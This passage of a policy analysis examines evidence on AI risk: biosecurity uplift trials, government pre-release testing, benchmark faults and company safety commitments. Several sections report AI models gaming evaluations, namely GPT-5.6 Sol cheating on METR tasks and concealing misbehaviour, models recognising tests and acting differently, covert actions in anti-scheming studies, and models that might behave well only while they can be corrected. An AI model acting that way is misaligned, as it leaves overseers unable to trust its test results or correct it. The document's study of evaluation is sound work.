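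The projections are still useful because they show where the disagreement lies. If Chinese production would grow at the same rate under either policy, strict controls leave the United States further ahead in both columns. But Huang argues that strict controls cause the faster growth. If he is right, the choice is between deals with slow growth and strict controls with fast growth, and the United States ends up with five times China's computing power either way. Officials who saw that ratio in 2030 couldn't tell from it which policy the United States had followed.

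Even in that case, strict controls would have given the United States some time. Rhodium Group projects that they would raise the American advantage in 2027 from sixfold to twelvefold, before Chinese factories had caught up. Whether a larger lead for three years would be worth the lost sales and the stronger Chinese chip industry depends on how soon advanced AI arrives and what the United States does in the meantime. Anthropic and Huang also disagree about that.

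## Tests of whether AI helps novices with dangerous biology

Researchers can run controlled experiments on whether AI helps people do biology, whereas nobody can rerun the past four years without chip controls. The worry is that a chatbot could give an untrained person enough expert help to make a biological weapon. Biosecurity researchers call this help "uplift", meaning how much access to an AI model improves someone's ability to do a harmful task compared with other tools, such as a search engine.

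Two of the best-known studies came out ten months apart. In the first, an AI model outscored nearly all the expert virologists who took the same test. In the second, beginners with access to AI did no better in a laboratory than those without it. Both studies were sound, but a policymaker who read only the first would probably want strict safeguards, while one who read only the second might see no need for them.

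### A test of expert knowledge

The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about practical problems in virology. The non-profit SecureBio developed it with academic partners and published it in April 2025. The 57 people who wrote the questions all had a PhD in virology or were working towards one. The developers removed any question that more than two-thirds of the experts who tried it could answer with the help of Google.

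Expert virologists with internet access scored an average of 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of them. The experts' low score is less surprising given that a correct answer required picking out every true statement from a list. The test's developers removed questions that experts found easy but not those that AI models found easy, which may exaggerate the models' lead.

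Clark thought the results should have people "sweating nervously", and he wrote in his headline that there was probably a "scaling law for bioweapon design", meaning that this ability would improve predictably as models grew. One test result can't establish a trend, but later models did improve. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that the latest models score 55% to 61%, about the same as teams of top virologists.

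### A trial in a laboratory

A high score didn't show that a beginner could use the model to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do. One of the researchers who tested this explained the gap between scores and practical help in a post for METR (2026).

In the summer of 2025, the non-profit Active Site gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that they gave 77 of these people, chosen at random, access to the internet and leading AI models, including o3, and gave the other 76 the internet without AI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests. Participants worked alone on five tasks modelled on the work of making a virus, and the staff who assessed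 their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant across all participants.

Because so few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have been anything from a moderate hindrance to a large help. They had not planned this analysis before the trial, so it deserves less weight.

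The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than 22 separate results would be, because nobody can finish a late step without finishing the earlier ones, so a small early lead will show up again at later steps.

### What nine successes can show

Nine people completed the core tasks, four of them in the AI group. If AI made no difference, each of the nine was about equally likely to come from either group, and the chance that exactly four would come from the AI group was 25%. If AI doubled a beginner's chance of success, each had about a two-thirds chance of coming from the AI group, and the chance of exactly four was 10%. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 2.4 in favor of no difference. A policymaker who thought the two possibilities equally likely before the trial should now be 71% confident that AI made no difference. If the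 alternative is that AI tripled the chance of success, the ratio is about 6 and she should be 86% confident.

This fits Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, which says the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". A moderate effect is still possible.

The trial is more informative about how many additional people could succeed. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates what would happen if AI enabled another 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. The annual chance of a lone terrorist causing an epidemic might then rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, though the estimate is very uncertain. A standard calculation from the trial's figures suggests that AI added at most about seven percentage points to the success rate. The trial can therefore be fairly good evidence against a 10-point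 rise even though it was too small to rule out a doubling, since doubling a 6.6% success rate adds less than seven points. The trial also supplied the materials and simplified some of the work, so making a virus without that help would presumably be harder.

### Where the help got lost

A third study helps explain why the first two don't contradict each other. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to AI raised their overall accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. That is less than a fourfold increase; the study reports "4.16×" more accurate because it compares the odds of a correct answer.

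Some of these novices took the Virology Capabilities Test, so their results can be set beside the others:

| | Score on the virology test | Completed the core laboratory tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with the internet | 5% | 6.6% |
| Novices with the internet and AI | 28% | 5.2% |
| Expert virologists with the internet | 22% | not tested |
| OpenAI's o3 alone | 44% | not applicable |

The novices' test scores probably come from only about ten people, who each answered many questions. The improvement is still large, and it shows that novices can get useful knowledge from a chatbot when the task is to answer questions. They scored lower than o3 did alone, so they didn't get everything they could have from the model.

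More of AI's benefit was lost in the laboratory. An expert who wrote a test question had already worked out what to ask, while a beginner has to notice that something is wrong, describe it and recognise a bad answer. Some of the work also depends on tacit knowledge, the skills people learn by watching and practising. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

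The models also gave bad advice. Joe Torres, one of the researchers who ran the trial, told a reporter that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports frequent errors in the participants' conversations with the models, and more accurate advice from 2026 models. The reason beginners failed matters for the forecast, because a better chatbot might help if bad advice misled them, but wouldn't help much if they were mainly clumsy.

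### Old models and slow trials

The trial ended on 22 August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results the following February. GPT-5 came out on 7 August, only two weeks before the end, so most of the participants' work relied on older models. The results were at least six months old when policymakers first saw them, and developers had released better models by then.

Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be suitable as an estimate of the worst case. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) complained more broadly that the testing of frontier models lags behind their development. Faster paperwork would reduce the delay in running a trial only a little, because participants need weeks to learn laboratory work. Researchers can give a new model the virology test as soon as it comes out, so policymakers get those results sooner than results from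 a trial, even though a trial is better evidence of what a beginner could do.

### Two ways to read the same results

Many biosecurity specialists focus first on what an attacker needs besides information. The microbiologist Michael Imperiale told the reporter who interviewed Torres that producing a deadly virus is "not as simple" as putting genetic material into cells and hoping. Bengio and colleagues report that other experts say equipment and regulated materials are hard to get. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) called for more precise accounts of how AI would lead to physical harm, and for better-controlled experiments. People with these views see the trial as confirmation that lack of knowledge was never the main obstacle.

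They may still worry about attackers who are already experts. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that AI agents can "raise the ceiling" for experts by letting them test far more designs. People with both the training and the desire to cause an epidemic are rare, but a trial of undergraduates does not measure how much AI would help such a person.

AI safety researchers tend to pay more attention to the direction of progress. Clark's main point about o3's score was that later models would probably beat it. On this view, a trial that finds no effect describes only the models available when it was run, and a government that waits for a positive result will start preparing too late.

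Opinion doesn't divide neatly by profession. David Relman, a microbiologist and biosecurity expert at Stanford, tested a chatbot for an AI company and found its answers alarming. He told the New York Times that it was "answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it", according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). Alex Sanderford, who oversees safety policy at Anthropic, was more reassuring. He said there was an "enormous difference" between plausible text and what someone would need to act, according to Futurism's *Frontier AI Models Giving Specific, Actionable Instructions to Perpetrate Bioterror Attack*. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to argue that biosecurity professionals rely too much on attackers being inexperienced. They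 work at SecureBio, which developed the virology test and so has some stake in whether people take the test seriously.

Relman and Sanderford could both be right, because Relman was judging the quality of the answers and Sanderford was talking about what a reader could do with them. Experts may also overestimate how much a beginner would get from an answer that experts find clear, and the forecasts of the trial offer some support for this.

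### What the experts expected

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, whether by accident or on purpose. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

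Most of the experts didn't expect AI to do this until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that o3 had already done it in April 2025.

Taken literally, this meant the median expert should have raised the estimate fivefold. Yet when the institute later surveyed another 77 forecasters, before they knew the result of the laboratory trial, their median estimate for a similar disaster was still 0.3%. They may have considered the test less important than the first group had. Reaching a threshold five years early can mean either that the danger has come early or that the threshold was a poor measure of it.

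This second group also predicted the result of the trial, and they were wrong in the other direction. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compare their forecasts with what happened:

| Median forecast of who would complete the core tasks | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
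| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew the work best, made the forecasts furthest from the result, although the groups were small. The experts underestimated how well AI would answer questions and overestimated how much it would help a beginner with lab work, so a policymaker can't correct their forecasts simply by assuming that AI will always do more than they predict.

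Of the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The estimates also moved noticeably closer together, unlike those in the adversarial collaboration. The trial may not explain all of these changes, since the forecasters also saw one another's answers.

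They expected 7% of the AI group to succeed if someone repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% with 2030 models. A repeat would also help distinguish between the two interpretations of the first trial. If much better models still made no difference, bad advice would be a less likely explanation for the first result.

### Safeguards adopted as a precaution

Anthropic and OpenAI adopted stricter protections without waiting for the trial. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under them in May 2025, a month before the participants started work, and OpenAI later did the same for ChatGPT Agent and its GPT-5 reasoning model. The protections include filters that check what users ask and what the model answers. Bengio and colleagues report that neither company had definitive evidence that its model had reached the danger level set in its own policy, but that neither could rule it out.

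In Anthropic's own trials, AI substantially helped people with tasks meant to stand in for acquiring a biological weapon. But Zhang and colleagues note that earlier studies of this kind had tiny samples, some with eight to ten participants.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to estimate the annual risk of a large epidemic if AI had enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. The median estimate was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if developers also kept their models proprietary and protected them against jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's restrictions), and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. It is hard to name an observation that would show these safeguards had prevented an attack.

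A policymaker would again learn very little from years without an epidemic. If these figures are right, she would need about 162 such years to go from 50% to 80% confidence that the measures work, and even then she would have learned only about the measures combined. The experts gave no estimate for safeguards on AI models without DNA screening, so there is no basis for crediting the AI companies with the full drop from 1.25% to 0.4%.

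The companies could publish the number of requests they block, but that number would be hard to interpret because it would depend on how many dangerous people tried, how many of them the filters missed, and how many students the filters blocked by mistake. Beginners with unfiltered models did no better than the others in the trial, so most of the beginners who encountered a filter in 2025 would probably have failed without it.

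Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of having trouble with safeguards, and concluded that the safeguards hardly reduced dangerous use. This is limited evidence against the newer protections, because only 11% of the participants used Opus 4, and a problem from a biology test may look much like a question from an ordinary biologist. Relman's experience is more worrying, because he was looking for dangerous answers and got them. The company then added safeguards, which he considered insufficient.

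Investigators could learn more by following up individual users. If the police found that someone had the intention and the materials to make a biological weapon, and had given up after a chatbot refused to help, this would be good evidence that a safeguard had worked. But the police would have to know whom to look for. Herald Business' *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions*, which relays a Wall Street Journal investigation from July 2026, reports that OpenAI suspended the accounts of users who had asked about biological weapons but did not report them to US law enforcement. No US law required it to. Experts who reviewed the conversations found some of the answers accurate and easy to follow. OpenAI says its safety measures have become significantly stronger.

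Hong and colleagues compared people using unfiltered AI with people using the internet but no AI. A future trial could also test the safeguards by adding a group that used the publicly available, filtered models. If the unfiltered group did much better than the internet group and the filtered group did not, the filters would have removed the advantage, at least for beginners. To have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6%, the researchers would need roughly 350 people in each group, about four and a half times as many as in the 2025 trial. They could use fewer if they also measured how far people got. But no trial can show how many attackers would switch to a freely downloadable model, from which users can remove the safeguards.

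The precaution can be reasonable without this proof. In the scenario the experts considered, cutting the annual risk from 1.25% to 0.4% would save at least 850 lives a year on average. If the AI safeguards accounted for even a tenth of that, they would be worth a good deal of inconvenience to biologists. However, the scenario assumed that half of non-experts could make an influenza virus, and in 2025 only about one in twenty beginners completed the trial's simpler tasks with AI.

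The safeguards therefore probably prevented very little harm by beginners that year, and the case for them depends on the risk from better models and more skilled users. Before anyone repeats the trial, a policymaker could ask the companies to state which results would lead them to tighten the filters and which to relax them. Otherwise a company could use either result to justify caution, crediting its existing safeguards if the trial finds no uplift and calling for stricter ones if it finds some.

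## Testing models before release

Governments test new models before the public can use them, to get results sooner than the 2025 laboratory trial did. These tests supply evidence for other policies, but they are also a policy measure, and they work only if their results can change what somebody does. Even a perfectly accurate test makes nobody safer if the developer would release the same model on the same day with the same safeguards whatever the result.

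### Who does the testing

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its researchers test how much models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, whether models might escape human control, and how easily a determined user can get round their safeguards. The institute examines unreleased models by agreement with their developers. It has no legal power to demand access to a model or stop a release, and it does not certify models as safe.

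The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, five major American developers (Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic) now give it early access to their models. They often provide versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that testers can measure what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The agreements are voluntary, and Congress has not made CAISI permanent by law.

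CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director whom the government trusts. Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, moved across the country and gave up his Anthropic shares to take the job, but lost it after four days. White House officials were reportedly concerned about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a legal dispute with the government. Many people who know how to test frontier models learned to do it at the companies that build them.

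### A review with secret rules

President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed in June 2026, directs security agencies to develop a classified benchmark for the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before giving other trusted partners access, and the government helps choose those partners. The order rules out compulsory licensing.

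The review could be useful even if it never stops a release. Hospitals and banks could get early access to a model that testers find unusually good at breaking into computers, and repair their systems before attackers can use the model.

Officials finished the detailed framework in August but had not published it as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on the framework, reports that it covers closed models, which developers don't release for download, that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It doesn't clearly define either condition. It excludes open models, and participation is voluntary. Advanced Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen therefore fall outside it, as Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) points out.

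The exact threshold for coverage is classified too, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Secrecy has an advantage, because a developer can't train a model on test questions the developer has never seen. But it also keeps outside researchers from finding mistakes in the test, and legislators from learning how many models the government reviewed or what happened to them.

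The administration has since moved towards letting companies police themselves. In September, Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside audits. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a step in the opposite direction from the June order. The companies later agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

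### Has a government test changed a release?

OpenAI introduced its GPT-5.6 models on 26 June 2026 but, at the government's request, at first gave them only to about 20 partners that officials had approved. *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department cleared a wide release in July after further testing by CAISI. This is the clearest case of government testing affecting a release, but the government has not said what the testers found. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (Kundu, 2026) cites a report that two White House offices had raised concerns, but mentions no test result.

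The delay of nearly two weeks improved safety somewhat if CAISI found a problem and OpenAI fixed it. If CAISI found nothing, the delay produced only a reassuring test result, which customers couldn't read. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to extensive testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*.

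The government intervened with Claude Fable 5 after Anthropic had released it on 9 June. Amazon researchers found a way round some of the model's safeguards, and on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

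Testing did change the safeguards here, but the important test came from another company, three days after release. Anthropic also says several less capable models, including competitors' models, could do what the Amazon report showed Fable 5 doing. If so, the suspension kept very little from attackers. Anthropic was defending its own product when it made this claim, but other researchers could check it if they had the report.

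The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls of this kind. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he could reimpose the restrictions. A developer deciding whether to volunteer a model for review therefore knows what the government can do if the model worries it. This makes voluntary review more likely to influence releases, but it also gives developers a reason to be careful about what they show testers.

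A test can also improve a model without delaying its release, so an outsider who looks only at release dates would miss the improvement. In 2025, OpenAI said that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and that the company had fixed them within one business day.

### Faulty tests

A test may be badly made. In 2026 OpenAI audited two programming benchmarks, standard sets of problems used to compare models, and found that large shares of the tasks were broken. One was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects that programmers had already screened for faults in 2024. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty checks, which rejected correct solutions. Even if the other 362 problems were all sound, about 16% of the set (82 problems) was faulty, so a model that solved every problem correctly could have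 scored only 84%.

OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. That exposure would raise their scores, while the faulty checks would lower them, so adding or subtracting a fixed amount would not correct the results.

Broken tasks are the easiest benchmark faults to repair, because a programmer can spot them by reading the tasks. But someone has to check, and developers had used SWE-bench Verified for about a year and a half before an audit reported its broken tasks. Far fewer people will be able to read the classified benchmark for the government's security review, so its faults may go unnoticed for longer.

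### When the score becomes the target

A sound test can also stop working because people start trying to score well on it. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns used in monetary policy tend to break down once a government tries to use them for control. The general version, known as Goodhart's law, is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. For example, a school that has to raise its exam results may drill pupils for the exam, so that their marks improve more than their knowledge does.

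Safety scores can be inflated even when nobody is dishonest. Suppose a developer trains twenty versions of a model and releases the one with the best safety score. If the test's random errors are about as large as the real differences between the versions, then on average half of the winner's lead over the others is due to luck. The same errors wouldn't systematically inflate the score of a version chosen at random, but choosing the highest score favors versions whose scores were raised by error. A new test with different errors would show a smaller lead.

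In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology), Gasser and co-authors call this a "measurement trap". They argue that AI makes the problem worse because training can push a model towards whatever raises its score, without a person having to work out how to game the test. They want regulators to use several measures that pull against each other, and every major test to expire unless someone revalidates it. They also want regulators to watch for signs that a test is becoming less useful, such as scores that suddenly reach the maximum or gains that don't appear in real use.

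A finished model normally stays the same during a test, so Gasser and co-authors go too far when they write that models absorb the lessons of an evaluation while taking it. An evaluation affects later versions if developers train on similar tasks or use the results to choose between versions. Testers can therefore keep a test useful for longer by keeping its questions secret. They could also withhold the detailed results, but developers need them to fix the problems the test found.

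Regulators also need records of how a model behaves in use, because without them nobody can tell whether its test results predicted that behavior accurately. Gasser and co-authors cite a March 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that methods for monitoring AI systems after release are much less developed than methods for testing them beforehand.

### When a model recognises the test

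Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that detected emissions tests and fully activated the cars' pollution controls only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. An AI model may learn to behave differently in tests without anyone programming it to.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured how well models can recognise a test. They used 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, and the human comparison group scored 92%.

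The 83% figure measures what a model can do when someone asks it to look for a test, which it may not otherwise think about. In its September 2025 safety report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that the model wrote, unprompted, that it might be in a test in about 13% of the transcripts from one set of automated tests. That figure leaves out any suspicions the model didn't express, and it would probably change if the tests looked more or less artificial. Because the 83% and the 13% measure different things, a policymaker can't compare them to see whether awareness is growing. In June 2026, METR (2026) observed "substantial situational awareness" in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but gave no rate.

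There is some evidence that models behave differently when they are aware of being tested. In a 2025 study, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 not to act covertly, for example by withholding information. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they were in a test. Raising this awareness experimentally made covert actions rarer, and lowering it made them more common. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside the tests, although the study doesn't show that most of it would.

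When a model often recognises that it is being tested, good results are weaker evidence of safety, because the model might behave differently outside the test. They still aren't evidence of danger, since it may behave just as well when it isn't being tested.

### One model, three scores

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the GPT-5.6 models, shows how much a result can depend on one scoring decision. METR summarises a model's ability as a 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, not how long the model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains.

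To estimate it, METR gives the model software tasks of many lengths and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a person would need for the task, h is the time horizon, and b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half.

The difficulty with GPT-5.6 Sol was that it cheated. METR uses this word when a model raises its score by exploiting a flaw in the test or breaking the rules of the task. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up, and the estimate depended on what to do with those attempts:

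| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The estimates range from about a day and a half of skilled work to nearly seven working weeks. The widest interval extends to more than five working years.

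How testers score cheating can make a large difference to a model's measured time horizon, the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, cheats on five and fails three. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if the testers discard the five attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. These tasks are therefore too long for the model under the first two scoring rules, but within its time horizon under the third.

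When a model cheats on some test tasks, counting those attempts as failures shows how often it did the job as instructed, but it might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it had been unable to cheat. Counting the attempts as successes assumes that it would have solved all of those tasks honestly. Discarding the attempts assumes that the model found those tasks no harder than the others, which is doubtful if it cheated mainly when it was stuck.

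METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. Even the lowest depends on how well METR detected the cheating. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The highest estimate is far outside the range the tests can measure, since only five of the 228 tasks are meant to take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the result to a bathroom scale that reads 130 pounds when you're barefoot and over 3,000 when you're in boots.

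METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models in software and research tasks, and that it would not enable fully automated AI research. This judgement may well be right, but it relies partly on other test scores shared by OpenAI, the company under review. METR also based it on the long-term trend in AI abilities.

OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says this did not change its conclusions. But it warns that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on confidential information, and that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

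The cheating reassured METR in one respect, because OpenAI had noticed and reported other misbehaviour by the model, which suggested that the company would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR added that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Policymakers therefore can't conclude from fewer reported problems alone that models have become safer.

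### Which of Karnofsky's problems can better tests remove?

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, described this difficulty several years earlier. He wished that AI safety research were more like car safety research, where a test crash shows fairly well what would happen in a real one. In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, published on Cold Takes, he gives four reasons why the two differ in this way.

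Good behaviour and skilful concealment look alike, which Karnofsky calls the Lance Armstrong problem. Armstrong won the Tour de France seven times and seemed unusually clean until investigators exposed his doping programme. Better tests could reduce this problem considerably. Karnofsky suggests examining the inner workings of models, which should be harder to disguise than behaviour, and putting extra effort into auditing randomly chosen work. Making tests look more like ordinary use would also help.

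The King Lear problem is that an AI system might behave well only while people can still retrain it or switch it off. In Shakespeare's play, Lear gives his kingdom to two daughters who flatter him while he is in power and despise him afterwards. Regulators caught Volkswagen cheating on emissions tests partly because someone could test the cars on the road, but nobody can responsibly give an AI system a real opportunity to take power. Testers can simulate one, though the result is informative only if the system mistakes the simulation for reality. They can make simulations more convincing, but they would have to keep doing so as models got better at recognising them.

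The lab mice problem is that existing systems may be too limited to show the behaviour researchers want to study, much as mice are imperfect substitutes for human patients. The problem has become less serious since Karnofsky described it. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to conceal misbehaviour, so researchers can now study concealment in a leading model instead of guessing about it. This change came from more capable models rather than better tests.

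Better tests can help least with what Karnofsky calls the first contact problem, which is that nobody knows what systems far more capable than humans would be like, and none exist to test. Developers could make each new model only slightly more capable than the last and test it thoroughly before continuing. They would then at least never rely on results from a much weaker system. Such a rule would limit the pace of development, and testers would need the power to make developers wait.

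### What a flawed test is good for

Most reasons for doubting a pass on a safety test don't apply to a failure. A model that hides its faults has no reason to fake a dangerous fault. In the earlier example of a corrupted test, a pass barely raised confidence that a system was safe, but a failure would lower it from 50% to 20%.

Tests of ability can be informative in a similar way. A model that finds a serious software flaw during a test has shown that it can find such flaws, but one that finds none may have had poor instructions or held back. Cheating is an exception, because it can make a model look more capable than it is. METR checked how GPT-5.6 Sol had got its answers and discovered cheating that the score alone would not have revealed.

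Several weak tests can also add up to strong evidence if they fail for different reasons. Suppose a model behaves well in tests, an examination of its inner workings finds nothing wrong, and a limited release passes without trouble. If each result has a likelihood ratio of only 2 and their errors are independent, together they raise confidence that the model is safe from 50% to 89%. Three behavioural tests that the model recognises as tests would add much less. The restricted release of GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners could have supplied a different kind of evidence, if OpenAI and the government kept a record of what went wrong.

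CAISI could make its work easier to judge without publishing anything secret. It could report how many of its more than 40 evaluations found a serious problem, how many led the developer to strengthen safeguards or delay a release, and how many serious problems were discovered later that the evaluations had missed. If fifteen evaluations had led to changes, legislators would have a good reason to keep funding them. If none had, either the developers had left little to find or the tests had little influence, and the number of missed problems would help show which.

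## Company safety promises and New York City's hiring-algorithm law

Testing a model shows a government little about how its developer behaves, such as whether it guards the model against theft or gives its safety staff any authority. Governments have mostly relied on companies' promises about such behavior. Outsiders have struggled to tell whether AI companies kept these promises, even though they were written down. A New York City law on hiring software suggests that a legal duty doesn't always make compliance easier to check.

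### The White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included searching their models for dangerous flaws, sharing information about risks, and protecting their model weights, the numbers learned in training that a thief could use to run a copy of the model. The White House created no system for checking whether the companies kept their commitments.

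At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025. Each would say what level of risk it considered intolerable, and would not develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. Days before the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) published an account of its progress and said an update to its framework was still to come. The Seoul promise was stricter than the White House ones, but each company set its own limit and judged whether its models had reached it.

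In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies that signed the commitments. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company empowers its trust and safety team. A company earned that point if its public documents named such a team and showed that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Two researchers independently answered all 30 questions for each company, using what it had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the answers and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

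The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 23% in another, and the companies' individual scores fit the lower figure.

These scores measure disclosure. The researchers couldn't inspect the companies' security or sit in on their decisions, and only one of the eight commitments had obliged the companies to publish anything. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so even a company with excellent security would score zero if it disclosed nothing. A company may also have good reason to keep details of its defences from thieves. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that at least one company had disclosed something on each of the three security questions.

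They also ignored leaks and press reports because they thought it fairer for each company to control its score by deciding what to publish. This is fairer to the companies, but it makes the score less useful to policymakers, who would rather have a measure that companies can't control.

Some of the high scores also mean little. The companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated images and sound, partly because companies that made no such products got the points automatically. Meta earned the child-protection point for its partnership with Thorn, a child-safety organisation, although Wang and colleagues say that encryption on Meta's platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

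Even a perfect measure of the companies' conduct wouldn't show whether the promises changed it. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they had commercial reasons to do that anyway. Rishi Bommasani, one of Wang's co-authors, had already said it wasn't clear whether companies would have taken the same steps without the commitments, according to MIT Technology Review's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024). The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect the first group scored higher because its business practices fitted the commitments better. To find out what signing changed, they would have needed scores from before July 2023, or from similar companies that never signed.

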